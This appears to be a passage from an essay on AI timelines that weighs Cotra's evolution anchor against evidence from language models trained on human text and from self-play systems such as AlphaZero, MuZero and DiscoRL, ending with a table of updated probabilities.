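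Language models learn from data that took people a great deal of thinking to produce. About 100 billion people have ever lived. At Cotra's figure of roughly 10^24 FLOP per lifetime, human thought totals roughly 10^35 FLOP, 200 million times what xAI used to train Grok 4. This is only a rough upper figure, since many people died as children and few of people's thoughts were written down. The brains that did this thinking also had to evolve first. The compute used to train a language model therefore doesn't measure how much compute a search starting from nothing would need.

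Language models provide little evidence about whether evolution was lucky, because they learn from text that an intelligent species has already written. Suppose intelligence evolved on only one planet in 10^1000. The civilisation on that planet would still have libraries, and its engineers could still train a predictor on them. They would be nearly as likely to succeed as engineers on a planet where intelligence evolved easily.

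However, text alone was not enough to make language models work. Engineers also had to find a kind of network that could learn from it and a way to train that network. Shulman and Bostrom worried in 2012 that neurons might have hidden features that AI designers would miss. Today's systems use very simple artificial neurons, and developers train them by calculating how a small change in each connection would affect the error. The broad success of this approach makes it less likely that biological neurons have an indispensable hidden feature, though the networks may still lack whatever lets a child learn from so few examples. The idea of a neural network also came from studying brains, so evolution contributed to this part of the design too.

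Engineers seem to have found at least partial substitutes for two of the three remaining candidates for a hard step in brain evolution, the first neurons and the learning rules in the basic brain plan. They have not needed a substitute for the third, the step from apes to humans, because they train AI systems on human writing, which already contains the results of that step.

The objection matters much less for forecasting. Engineers have the text and no reason to do without it, so forecasts depend on how hard it is to build AI with that text available. The objection would matter if imitating people could not take AI beyond what people have already done. The mathematics preprints are some evidence against such a limit, although people chose the problems and may have done much of the work.

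Reinforcement learning also offers a way past the ceiling. The developer lets a model try many solutions and strengthens whatever led to a correct answer, so the model can learn methods that no person demonstrated. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it trained this way without worked solutions. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%. But DeepSeek began with a model that had already learned to predict human text, and nobody has got comparable results in mathematics by starting from an untrained network.

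### Systems that learned without human examples

Systems that learn by playing against themselves come closest to a search from nothing. In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules of Go and at first played at random. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, which had learned partly from human games. Their next system, AlphaZero, used the same method for chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go, and surpassed the strongest existing program in each.

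AlphaZero trained on chess for about nine hours, while 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated its games. At the chips' rated speed, that is roughly 10^22 operations, tens of thousands of times fewer than Grok 4 used. Human examples were unnecessary for this, and perhaps even a handicap. But DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game, and each could play only its own game.

Later systems needed less help and covered more ground:

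| System | What it learned without human examples | What the engineers still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero (2019) | Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games, without being given the rules | A score or a winner for every game |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | More than 150 tasks with the same settings, including finding diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* | A reward at each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond |
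| DiscoRL (2025) | A new learning rule, which beat rules designed by people on Atari games | The networks, the games and a method for improving the rule |

DiscoRL most resembles evolution, because it searched over ways of learning by testing them on a population of simulated players. But the search only produced a better way to learn video games. None of these systems acquired language or could take on the professional tasks that language models attempt.

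Game-playing AI systems may have stayed narrow for at least two reasons. One is that a game has a fixed set of moves, a clear score and a simulator that takes little compute to run, so a system can master it without general intelligence. A richer world might produce a more general system, but nobody knows how rich it would have to be. Ahuja and Schmidt gave up on that question when they reviewed the evolution anchor. The other possible reason is that nobody has trained these systems with enough compute. Epoch AI searched for game-playing systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and found none, so the failure to become general at this small scale is weak evidence about what 10^30 FLOP would do. That failure also does little to show that the evolution anchor is too high, because no such search has produced a general system with any amount of compute.

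### How much weight the evolution anchor keeps

Cotra gave about 80% probability to hypotheses that require less compute than the evolution anchor, 10% to the anchor itself, and 10% to larger requirements. If the evolution of intelligence depended on luck, the anchor's 10% could belong with the larger requirements. To see how newer evidence changes these probabilities, suppose that today's results are k times as likely if one of the lower-compute hypotheses is right as they are if AI needs 10^41 FLOP or more.

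| Times likelier under the cheaper hypotheses | Weight left on the evolution anchor | Chance that AI needs far more than 10^41 FLOP, if evolution needed no luck | The same chance, if the anchor is far too low because of luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 3.8% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The right row depends on how one interprets the abilities described above. Someone who agrees with LeCun expects language models to do well on exams and code while still missing something essential. On that view the results are about as likely either way, so the first row applies. Someone who thinks that contributing to mathematical research is most of what transformative AI requires should choose the last row or go further.

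A factor between 3 and 10 seems reasonable. If the anchor were right, it would be surprising that systems can do weeks of engineering work using about a hundred-trillionth of its computation, but their uneven abilities and reliance on human text suggest they may still lack some ingredient. On the other hand, Grok 4's training used about 500 times the computation of a human lifetime, the starting point of Cotra's lowest-computation hypothesis, and nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has followed yet. This shifts some probability from that hypothesis to all the others, including the evolution anchor.

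If the factor is between 3 and 10, evolutionary luck can add at most 1 to 4 percentage points, rather than 10, to the chance that AI is extremely far off. Someone who thinks the current approach will stall should give evolutionary luck more weight. Even then, engineers would start with working networks and a written record of human thought, so they would have to make up only for the luck that went into evolving the parts these still lack.
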